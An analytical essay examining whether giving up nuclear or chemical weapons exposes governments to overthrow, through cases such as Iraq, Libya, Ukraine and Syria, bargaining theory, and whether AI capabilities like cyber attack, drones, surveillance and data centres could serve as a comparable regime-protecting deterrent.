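In February 2014, after months of protest, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled the country. Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. Russia then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provides for. American and British ministers met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris, but his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, stayed away although he was in the city. Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which Russia owed nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had only ever promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum's second point contradicts this.

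Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October. In February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again, and warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 bargain. Russia launched a full invasion five days later and vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion the next day.

Russia broke the promises it made in the Budapest Memorandum. The United States and Britain kept theirs, which were limited, and later sent Ukraine many weapons that the memorandum did not require. Ukraine supports the disarmament lesson's premise about broken promises at least as well as Libya does. It fits the premise about overthrow badly, because Russia tried to overthrow the Ukrainian government in 2022 but failed to take Kyiv.

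### Whether the warheads would have deterred Russia

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because nothing else would reliably deter a Russian attack and no Western country would promise to defend it. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 made this argument look farsighted. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having done so, and that no Ukrainian believed Russia would have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

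Steven Miller of Harvard argued the opposite in the same issue. He doubted that Ukraine could become a nuclear power safely, and the practical difficulties were large. Ukrainian engineers would have had to bypass the Russian codes or take the warheads apart and rebuild them. The warheads would also have needed servicing as they aged, and the factories that did this were in Russia. Ukraine's long-range missiles could reach the United States, but they were poorly suited to a target as near as Moscow.

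These obstacles would have lasted only a few years. Ukraine had uranium mines, good physicists and one of the largest missile factories in the world, so a determined government could probably have had a small working arsenal well before 2014. The political obstacles were greater. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and Russia and the United States both wanted the warheads removed. Refusal would have meant sanctions when the country most needed loans, and Russia might have attacked while the warheads were still unusable. Ukraine had perhaps a one in five chance of overcoming these obstacles and keeping a working deterrent.

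If Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, Russia would very probably not have sent tanks towards Kyiv in 2022. It is less certain that the weapons would have kept Russia out of Crimea. Russia took it in a few weeks with hardly any shooting, and a Ukrainian threat to destroy a Russian city over it would have been hard to believe, because Russia could have destroyed Ukraine in return.

Disarmament also helped Ukraine's relations with the West, a benefit that the argument about deterrence leaves out. The Western governments that armed Ukraine in 2022 had been on fairly good terms with it for most of three decades. They might have kept their distance if it had defied them over nuclear weapons.

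### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan and Belarus also sent their Soviet warheads to Russia and received nearly identical memoranda in Budapest on the same day. Nobody has invaded either country. In January 2022 Kazakhstan's president invited Russian-led troops to help put down riots, and they left within two weeks. Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke the memorandum's promise about economic pressure. The United States denied this and said the memorandum was not legally binding. Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, has relied on Russia to stay in power, and in 2023 he began hosting Russian nuclear weapons, which remain under Russian control.

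Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and received the same security assurances, so disarmament alone cannot explain why Russia attacked only Ukraine. Of the three, only Ukraine was moving away from Moscow. Its lack of nuclear weapons may have made the attack possible, but it was not the motive.

### What Syria handed over

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than a thousand people. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad, which was fighting a civil war and denied responsibility. Syria, under pressure from both Russia and the United States, agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over its stockpile to avert the strikes, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* recounts.

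Syria declared 1,300 tons of chemicals. According to the OPCW (2024), a joint UN-OPCW mission had removed all of them by September 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared.

Syria's list of its chemical weapons was incomplete. UN News (2025) reported that Assad's government amended it 20 times without ever satisfying the inspectors. In April 2017 the government attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which it was no longer supposed to have. A year later chlorine killed civilians in Douma. The United States responded to both attacks with air strikes, the second time with Britain and France. The strikes were brief punishments for using chemical weapons, and none of the three countries used them to try to remove Assad.

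Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after an offensive that lasted less than two weeks. Assad fled to Moscow, and Israel bombed what it believed were his remaining chemical weapons to keep them from the new rulers.

Syria's new government let the inspectors in. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they were finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and had information on more than a hundred further sites that might be connected with the programme. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Syria's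 ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect ever to produce a completely accurate declaration, a problem Iraq also had after 1991.

### What the handover changed

The order of events in Syria fits the disarmament lesson, but the details fit it poorly. Assad gave up his chemical weapons under American threats and fell eleven years later.

Assad gained from the deal. It spared him an American attack in 2013, when he was losing ground, and left him in power. Russia sent its air force in 2015 and turned the war in his favour. When he fell in 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened his ally Hezbollah, and his own soldiers would not fight. He still had some chemical weapons then, and more mustard gas and sarin would not have solved any of those problems.

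The full stockpile had not protected Assad very well either. Syria had built it largely to deter Israel, yet Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, when the stockpile was intact, and struck Syria again in early 2013. The weapons gave Assad something to trade, but their use at Ghouta also brought on the threat that forced him to trade them. Obama had stayed out of the war until that attack.

Syria's ruler kept part of his chemical arsenal and used it, so the case doesn't show what happens to rulers who give up their weapons. It better supports a complaint made by states that press others to disarm, that rulers cheat. In the OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), Fernando Arias, the organisation's head at the time, spoke of "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

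### Famous overthrows and quiet disarmaments

The disarmament lesson rests on cases that people remember because they ended badly. Choosing cases by how they ended is selection bias, and it can make a rare outcome look like a rule. People around the world saw pictures of Gaddafi's death in 2011, but few know that Albania had chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2007. India and South Korea destroyed theirs soon afterwards, and no foreign power overthrew any of these governments.

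Kerr names eight states that gave up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them: South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan. Adding Syria, for its chemical weapons, makes nine. Foreign powers overthrew two of the nine governments or gave decisive help to those who did. Supporters of the lesson can fairly object that some of these cases are irrelevant to Kim Jong Un. Kerr thinks the three states that inherited Soviet warheads have limited relevance to others. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to their own protector, which had no wish to overthrow them. The share of governments overthrown therefore depends heavily on which objections one accepts.

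| Cases counted | Number of states | Governments overthrown by foreign powers or with their decisive help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 9 | 2 |
| Leaving out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | 6 | 2 |
| Also leaving out South Korea and Taiwan | 4 | 2 |
| Also leaving out South Africa, whose rulers were giving up power anyway | 3 | 2 |

Each omission is defensible, and together they raise the share from under a quarter to two thirds. Omitting Syria as well, because Assad cheated, would make it two out of two. North Korea's argument starts from roughly that position.

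A fair count would set the criteria for including states before looking at what happened to them. It might cover every government that a stronger state threatened over its weapons, and could reasonably start from Pauly's count of at least twenty-one such threats. It would have to include governments that refused to disarm, because the supposed lesson is that disarming is more dangerous than refusing. Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 would then count as states that kept a programme and were bombed for it.

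The count should also include hostile governments that never had a programme to give up. The United States overthrew Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989 and the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2001, and neither had disarmed. Washington tends to press hardest for disarmament where it already dislikes the ruler, and those are the rulers it is most likely to overthrow whether or not they disarm. Disarmed rulers could therefore be overthrown quite often without disarmament being the cause.

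A perfect list of cases would still be too short to settle much. If two of four governments fell after disarming, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. If two of nine fell, it runs from about 3 to 60 per cent. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but they are not, because Gaddafi had Iraq in mind when he negotiated and some of the same American officials dealt with both countries. Even fewer states have defied serious threats and ended up with a bomb.

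## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of these seven cases, stronger states wanted a weaker one to give up or limit a weapons capability.

| State | What it had | Demand | Promise | Did others believe it had complied? | What followed | Who removed the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Unfinished nuclear programme; chemical and biological weapons | Give up all of them, and longer-range missiles | A possible end to sanctions | No | Sanctions stayed; invasion in 2003 | American-led army |
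| Libya, 2003–11 | Early nuclear programme; mustard agent | Give up both, and longer-range missiles | End of American sanctions; better relations | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Sanctions ended; NATO bombing in 2011 | Rebels with NATO air support |
| North Korea, 1994–2026 | Plutonium, later a finished arsenal | A freeze, later full disarmament | Aid; in 2005, a statement that the US had no intention of attacking | No | Deals collapsed; no invasion | Nobody |
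| Iran, 2015–26 | Uranium enrichment | Limits and inspections | Sanctions relief | Yes, inspectors did until 2019 | US withdrawal in 2018; attacks in 2025 and 2026 | Nobody, though the attackers killed its leader |
| South Africa, 1989–94 | Six bombs | Join the NPT; end apartheid | End of sanctions | Yes | Sanctions ended | Voters |
| Ukraine, 1994–2026 | Soviet warheads it could not fire | Send them to Russia | Respect for its borders; money and reactor fuel | Yes | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 | Nobody, though Russia tried |
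| Syria, 2013–24 | Chemical weapons | Surrender them | No American strikes over Ghouta | No | Brief strikes in 2017 and 2018 | Syrian rebels |

Iraq and Libya were the only cases in which a government fell to foreign force, and of the two, only Libya had convinced Washington that it had disarmed. Proving compliance ended the sanctions on Libya and South Africa, relief that Iraq never got, but it did not protect Libya's government from attack.

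In most of the cases, the weaker state gave up warheads, centrifuges or nerve agent, which it could replace only slowly if at all. In return it mostly got promises, which a new president could quickly withdraw. Ukraine did a little better because it also got reactor fuel, which nobody could take back after delivery. Iran kept some of its centrifuges under the 2015 deal, so it could start enriching more uranium again after the United States left the deal.

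### Why more pressure can persuade less

Pauly set out the assurance dilemma in a 2024 article and developed it in his book the next year. Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* summarises the article. A government under threat compares what will happen if it refuses with what will happen if it complies, and it has a reason to comply only if it expects to fare better by doing so.

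To look serious, the coercing state moves troops to the border, recruits allies and passes sanctions into law. Each step makes punishment after a refusal more likely. But the troops could also invade a country that has complied, the allies may have demands of their own, and lifting the sanctions may take another law. If the chance of punishment rises as much after compliance as after refusal, the threat is more frightening but gives the target no more reason to comply. Pauly therefore thinks the United States has trouble coercing weak countries because it is so strong.

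Rewards do not solve this problem, because a loan is worth little to a ruler who expects an air strike after accepting it. But a ruler may give in without being certain of being spared. Pauly calls this a "concession gamble", and the worse the threatened punishment, the more risk a ruler will accept to avoid it. American governments seem to give little attention to assurances. Pauly counts about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in their published national security strategies since 1987.

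### Why a coercer might punish anyway

Punishing a state has drawbacks for the punisher too, so it is not obvious why anyone would punish a government that had given in. One reason is that the offer to spare it was never sincere. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also want to make an example of the state it punishes. In 1975 Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*.

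Sincere coercers can also fail, often because they use one punishment for several complaints. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on threats Pauly builds on, noticed that his children defied him once they saw he was "mad already". In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in exchange for five detainees. Iran released them, and the money went to a fund in Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

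A state applying pressure can also lose control of its own side. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, and let it march away. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and did not accept the terms, and some attacked the column. The modern equivalent might be an ally with its own air force, or a legislature that refuses to lift sanctions.

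Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or leads it to demand more. Iraq's leaders faced this danger whenever they considered confessing.

Pauly's remedies for sincere coercers follow from these causes. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one brings some relief. It can buy off or exclude anyone likely to wreck the deal. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so that confessing reveals nothing new. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, adds that sanctions could expire unless renewed, so that politicians would not have to vote for what looks like a reward to an enemy. None of these remedies helps if the coercer demands that the ruler step down, because complying would then be the punishment.

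Governments give way more often than the disarmament lesson suggests. Pauly counts twenty-one attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes. Fifteen of them (71 per cent) won some concession, about twice the usual rate for threats between states. The count is generous because it includes temporary concessions, such as North Korea's freeze in 1994. Four of the fifteen also came from West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan (twice), which relied on American protection. Without those four cases, eleven of seventeen attempts still won concessions.

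Pauly adds that broken bargains should be rare in the historical record, because states seldom make bargains with a coercer they don't trust. The few famous betrayals are therefore weak evidence of how often governments have refused a deal because they feared betrayal.

### The older idea of a commitment problem

Because war is costly for both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is the commitment problem, in which no higher authority can enforce a deal and both sides know that at least one of them will later have a reason to break it.

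Fearon applies this to bargaining over sources of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Weapons pose the same difficulty, since a state that gives them up is less able to resist the next demand.

Fearon also uses the idea to explain preventive war. Suppose that a rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and p₂ later. Fearon shows that its rival will attack now, whatever the rising state offers today, if

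δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is what the war would cost the rival and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives to the future. For a patient rival, with δ close to 1, the right-hand side almost disappears, and even a modest expected shift in power is enough. The rival need not fear a later attack. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other state had grown stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same thing drives both the Finnish sort of case and the preventive sort, namely a large and rapid shift in power that nobody can promise not to exploit.

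A state with an unfinished programme can face this problem whether it disarms or continues. Disarming shifts power towards its enemies, who may then demand more. Continuing shifts power towards the state itself, which gives its enemies a reason to attack before the bomb is ready. A state with a finished arsenal faces only the first risk, because the shift that would have provoked an attack has already happened.

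Pauly describes assurance as a neglected type of commitment problem. It differs from the type studied earlier mainly in timing. Earlier scholars asked what a concession would lead to later, while Pauly mainly asks whether the punishment currently threatened will come even if the state makes the concession. Iraq faced the problem Pauly describes, because the Security Council never lifted its sanctions. Libya and Iran did receive relief, and their trouble came years later.

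The lesson North Korea drew is mostly about that later danger, which Pauly's remedies do little to address. They helped to secure Gaddafi's agreement in 2003, but they could not bind an American president elected five years later. Pauly says the immediate fear matters more in deciding whether a bargain happens at all, and that seems right. But a ruler who expects to hold power for decades has good reason to worry about both.

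The problem can delay even a first step because each side wants the other to be the one relying on a promise, as happened in this autumn's talks between Washington and Tehran. Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that diplomacy had intensified by 9 November.

### Fear as an excuse

A government that does not want to disarm can always say that it would if it could trust the other side. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states exaggerate in this way when they bargain, so their rivals learn to discount what they hear. In July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Serbia, and the sincere Russian warnings that followed changed few minds in Berlin.

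One way to test whether a government's stated fear is real or an excuse is to strengthen the assurances it is offered while keeping the threat unchanged. A government that was really afraid should then change its position, while one that was making excuses will raise a new objection. On Pauly's ratings, Libya passed this test in December 2003. North Korea did worse in 2005, when it received a written American statement that it faced no attack and demanded a reactor within two days.

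Iran fits the theory poorly. It cut back its weapons work in 2003, when an American army was in a neighbouring country and nobody in Washington was trying to reassure it. Pauly accepts this but points out that the concession was partial, because Iran moved to work it could more easily deny. Iraq's readmission of inspectors in 2002 was similar. A frightening enough threat can apparently make a government give up something even when it has little trust in the other side, though perhaps not its whole programme.

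### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and the rewards of disarming, such as trade and loans, at 5. The ruler puts the chance of overthrow at 10 per cent after disarming and 3 per cent with a finished arsenal. Disarming is then worth 0.90 × 100 + 5 = 95, and having a finished arsenal is worth 0.97 × 100 = 97. A ruler who already has the arsenal should keep it unless the rewards of disarming are worth more than 7.

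A ruler who is still building has to survive until the arsenal is ready. Building is worth 97 multiplied by the chance of surviving that long, so it beats 95 only if the risk of overthrow before then is below about 2 per cent (1 − 95/97). Spread over five years of work, that is roughly 0.4 per cent a year.

Suppose two states differ only in how exposed they are while they build. The first has some kind of shield, and its ruler runs a 1 per cent risk of overthrow before the bomb is ready. Building is worth 96, so the lesson barely holds. The second has no shield, so the risk is 20 per cent and building is worth less than 78. Its ruler would do much better to disarm, even though a finished bomb would be equally useful to both rulers.

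States can shield a weapons programme from attack in several ways. In *Seeking the bomb*, Narang (2022) describes "sheltered pursuit", in which a state builds its weapons under the protection of a major power, and puts Israel, Pakistan and North Korea in this group. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* says such tacit support partly explains why Israel could finish its weapons in the 1960s. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no comparable protection, and foreign aircraft bombed nuclear sites in all three. Secrecy can also protect a programme, but only until someone finds the site.

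The result depends heavily on how dangerous the ruler thinks disarming is. If that number changes and the others stay the same, the acceptable risk changes a great deal:

| Chance of overthrow the ruler expects after disarming | Value of disarming | Building pays if the risk before completion is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | It never pays |
| 10% | 95 | 2% |
| 20% | 85 | 12% |
| 30% | 75 | 23% |
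| 50% | 55 | 43% |

Libya could matter here even to a ruler who knew how little Gaddafi's centrifuges had achieved. If the events of 2011 led him to raise his estimate of the danger from 10 to 30 per cent, he would now accept a risk of up to 23 per cent to get a bomb. If he already had an arsenal, what he would lose by giving it up would rise from 7 to 27. That may be part of why offers of aid no longer interest Kim Jong Un. These changes would follow even if the danger were not real, because the ruler acts on his estimate.

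The example favours building too much in one respect, because it assumes that the programme succeeds. Suppose that a failed programme leaves the ruler with the same 10 per cent risk of overthrow and no rewards, an outcome worth 90. Then, even if nobody would ever attack, building is the better choice only when the chance of success is above about 71 per cent. Libya's chance was probably nearer 10 per cent.

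The example also assumes that a bomb makes overthrow less likely. If the danger comes from strikers or voters, as it did for de Klerk's party, a finished arsenal leaves the risk at 10 per cent and is worth only 90, so disarming is the better choice even before considering whether promises would be kept.

In a March interview published by Brown University (*A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran*, 2026), Pauly warned that Iran's new leaders might decide their mistake was not going for the bomb soon enough. The example implies that haste helps only if the shorter period of exposure outweighs the greater danger in each year.

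### Which premises survive

The best-supported premise is that nobody can hold stronger states to their promises. Pauly lists Libya, Ukraine and Iran as cases in which a coercer publicly broke an assurance, and in none of them could anyone punish the coercer enough to change its decision. The promises to Libya, however, did not cover a civil war.

Iraq and Libya are the only cases in which foreign powers overthrew a disarmed government. Neither country had a finished nuclear weapon to give up, which weakens the premise that they surrendered a strategic capability.

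The remaining premise, that keeping the capability would have saved the government, is most plausible for a ruler who has a finished arsenal and faces mainly foreign enemies. When a programme is still years from a bomb, the premise depends on the government having some other protection from attack in the meantime, which most governments lack.

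## Whether AI could protect a government as nuclear weapons do

The lesson that states drew from Iraq and Libya would apply to AI only if leaders believed that AI could keep foreign powers from removing them. Several leaders now describe frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, as something their countries can't safely leave to others, though they mostly seem to fear depending on a foreign supplier.

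### What governments have said about AI

Vladimir Putin has come closest to treating AI as a matter of survival. He told a Moscow conference that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could influence the views of entire nations, and that having its own was "a matter of national, technological and value-based sovereignty" for Russia (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). In April 2026 he said that Russia could "guarantee security and defense capabilities" only with its own models (TASS, *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*).

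He returned to the subject on 26 November 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes him as saying that outsiders must never be able to "press a button" and make everything stop working. He recalled that Russia's foreign partners had "simply left" and put its businesses in a difficult position. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people.

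Of these remarks, the April one comes closest to describing a guarantee of survival. But Putin was comparing Russian models with foreign ones and talking about the country's defences in general. Much of what he says about AI concerns growth, such as his target for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles (about $137 billion) to the economy by 2030. He also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so he has little need for a substitute.

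Ali Khamenei made the most direct link between AI and Iran's nuclear history. In an address published in August 2024, he said that Iran must master the "deep layers" of AI and not just use it. Otherwise, he warned, others might set up an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Iran would have to ask its permission (MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024)). In the version of the speech in Iran Daily's *Leader green lights ‘engagement’, nixes trust in enemy*, he blamed this plan on opportunists who wanted power. The argument resembles the narrow lesson he drew from Libya, that Iran should keep its knowledge and equipment, but he did not say that AI would protect his government.

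Iran's diplomats sounded more accommodating than Khamenei. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Iran backed legally binding rules and the "exclusively peaceful application of AI", while rejecting discriminatory limits. This position can be reconciled with Khamenei's worry about an agency that others would run, because the submission asked for rules made by consensus, which would let Iran block any it disliked.

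China's leader, Xi Jinping, talks about AI mostly in terms of self-reliance and growth. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that China must persist in being self-reliant in AI, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In a speech in Shanghai the next year, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), he called AI a new engine of world economic growth and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, as Xinhua's English report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), put it, presumably a complaint about American limits on selling chips to China. He would have been unlikely to say at such an event that AI keeps governments in power, so the speech is weak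 evidence of what he thinks in private.

Kim Jong Un wants AI mainly for his weapons. After watching tests of AI-equipped suicide drones in March 2025, he said that AI and unmanned equipment should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces (Sobhan (2025), *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones*). In September 2026 he asked his munitions factories for more AI and automation (Reddy (2026), *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). North Korea is a long way from frontier AI. In November it exhibited what analysts at 38 North think is its first chatbot (Dunya News (2026), *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*). Kim describes nuclear weapons, rather than AI, as the guarantee of the state's existence.

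Some American allies also worry about their suppliers, in a milder form of Putin's fear of the button. In June 2026, as AI executives gathered in France around the G7 summit, governments were debating how to depend less on American technology companies (North Korea Times' *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*).

None of Russia, China, North Korea or Iran seems to have publicly called AI a guarantee of a government's survival, or said that a government fell because it lacked AI, though one of them may have done so in a speech that drew little attention. Their public statements do show that leaders under sanctions already distrust a technology that others can withhold.

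### What makes a nuclear arsenal protective

A finished nuclear arsenal protects a government from foreign attack because it has four features that few other weapons combine. It can do vast harm, and no enemy doubts that it would. Enough of it would survive a surprise attack for its owner to retaliate. Rivals know that it exists, usually because its owner has tested a bomb. And the owner can use it without a supplier's consent. Ukraine could not use its Soviet warheads independently because the launch codes and the factories that serviced the warheads were in Russia.

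AI is a general technology, so the comparison depends on what a government would use it for.

| Capability | Harm to an attacker | Survival of a first strike | Visibility to rivals | Independence of suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished nuclear arsenal | Vast and certain | Good, if warheads are hidden or numerous | High after a test | High |
| AI for cyber attack | Possibly vast, but uncertain | Good for attacks planted in advance | Low, because a demonstration helps the enemy prepare | Low without chips |
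| AI in conventional forces | Limited to what the drones and missiles can do | Fair for drones that carry their own software | Fair once in use | Low without chips |
| AI against subversion and revolt | None | Poor if it runs in a few data centres | High for citizens | Often low |

The most important difference may be one the table leaves out, which is that a nuclear deterrent doesn't have to be the best in the world. North Korea has far fewer warheads than the United States, but they still protect it because even one could destroy a city. An AI system that finds weaknesses in enemy networks, or guides drones past enemy defences, is useful mainly if the enemy's AI can't stop it. A government with the second-best AI could therefore be badly exposed to the government with the best.

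### Cyber attack and conventional war

Cyber attack is the use of AI closest to a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". The paper classes it as "subnuclear" because it would give its owner sweeping advantages without cancelling a rival's nuclear deterrent. Such a weapon might still have protected Gaddafi. The governments that bombed Libya in 2011 had promised their voters a war with little sacrifice, and the prospect of weeks without electricity in Paris or London would have broken that promise.

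A government would struggle to make the threat of an AI cyber attack believable. A cyber attack usually exploits a flaw that the victim hasn't found. Demonstrating the attack lets the victim repair the flaw, whereas testing a nuclear bomb doesn't help an enemy survive the next one. The government would have to keep its best attacks secret and expect its enemies to believe in them without proof. It couldn't be sure the attacks would work either, because an enemy with better AI might already have repaired the flaws. Small attacks on other targets could build a reputation for skill, but they would not prove that a large one would work.

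The war on Iran showed how AI can be used in conventional fighting. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) describes Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other surveillance data to pick out possible targets. The United States reportedly used it to identify many of the more than 11,000 targets it struck. Strikes had killed as many as 17 senior Iranian officials by 3 March. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argued that humans could not really have been supervising the choice of targets on the first day, when there were about 41 strikes an hour.

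It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this, because the Americans had also gathered exceptional intelligence on Iran's leaders. The software helped a side that already had the aircraft, satellites and missiles, and Iran could not have done the same with a copy of Maven. A weaker state would gain more from AI in cheap drones, like those Kim is testing. Global Voices notes that Russia builds such systems for its war in Ukraine on freely available foreign models, including French, Chinese and American ones. Better drones could make an intervention slower and bloodier, which might have deterred the hesitant coalition that intervened in Libya in 2011 but would probably not have stopped the army that invaded Iraq.

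Global Voices also suggests that the killings in Tehran frightened Putin. The authorities shut down most of Moscow's mobile internet from 6 to 24 March, which disrupted shops and parts of the metro. Independent Russian media had already described him as anxious about his safety after the Americans seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. This account relies heavily on unnamed sources and on the timing, and the Kremlin's spokesman said only that the shutdown was for security. If the account is right, Putin's first reaction to AI was fear of being found through his phone signal or the phones of people near him. A few weeks later, he called for Russian AI models throughout the government and the armed forces.

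### Revolt and subversion

AI might protect a government better than a nuclear arsenal does against revolts like those that brought down Gaddafi and Assad. A government that could identify the organisers early would remove both the danger at home and the reason for foreign intervention. If Gaddafi had been able to do that in February 2011, NATO would have had no uprising to support. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime".

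Existing systems have a less impressive record. Journalists at Le Monde and Forbidden Stories found that Iran had acquired FindFace, a facial recognition system made by the Russian company NtechLab, to use against protesters. Moscow has used the same technology to identify protesters and men avoiding conscription. Iran still had its largest protests in years last winter, and its government ended them by killing thousands of people. Surveillance can help a government identify whom to arrest, but it still needs people to make the arrests, and Assad's soldiers had stopped fighting for him. More capable AI might reduce the need for loyal men, for instance by letting a few officers direct many armed drones. None of these governments has tested that in a revolt.

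None of this would hurt a foreign attacker. Iran's government had put down the protests by the time an air strike killed Khamenei. A system that records where everyone goes could even help an attacker if a foreign intelligence service broke into it.

Putin also wants Russia to have its own AI so that foreigners can't shape what its citizens think. This is a defence against subversion, and so relates to the fear Saif al-Islam described, that the West would support an uprising. Its value is difficult to judge. The Libyans who rose in 2011 had just watched two neighbouring rulers fall, and a pro-government chatbot would probably not have kept that news from them. Controlling information can also make it harder to build AI. In the spring of 2026, Russia's attempt to block VPNs, which let people evade censorship, knocked out banking apps and government websites. Global Voices expects the restrictions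 to cut Russian programmers off from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models.

### Data centres, chips and weights

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A government could keep copies in a dozen bunkers, so an enemy would find it very hard to destroy the model itself. But running it for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once, takes large data centres full of specialised chips. These buildings can't move and need a great deal of power and cooling.

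In the 2026 war, Iran showed how exposed data centres are. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. The strikes disrupted banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region.

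Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in American military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains that the American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. No outsider has established whether the strikes interrupted that work, but they did not stop the American campaign.

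Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers, without destroying the servers. Chillers are often in the open, as are diesel generators and gas turbines. Owners have mostly used fences and cameras to guard against spies and saboteurs on the ground. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might now need missile defence. Burying data centres would help, but they would still need a way to release heat, and American bombs hit Iran's enrichment plants even though they were underground.

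Large countries can spread the risk across many data centres. The United States lost the use of a few commercial buildings in the Gulf but had many more at home. A ruler whose security depended on two or three data centres near the capital could lose most of that protection in one night, and would know this in advance. Copies of the model weights stored in bunkers would be of little use until he found somewhere to run them.

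Putin would also need someone to sell him replacement chips. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the importance of computing power today with that of uranium in the nuclear era. Bryanski reports that Western sanctions have held back Russian AI by blocking imports of hardware, including microchips. Putin has called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable, yet a Jamestown piece is titled *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Nobody can take back an open model that Russian engineers have already downloaded, but Russia will still need others to make the chips for its successors. Suppliers may also build tracking into the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI chips to include security features such as geolocation, which would give a hostile government the location of every data centre that used them.

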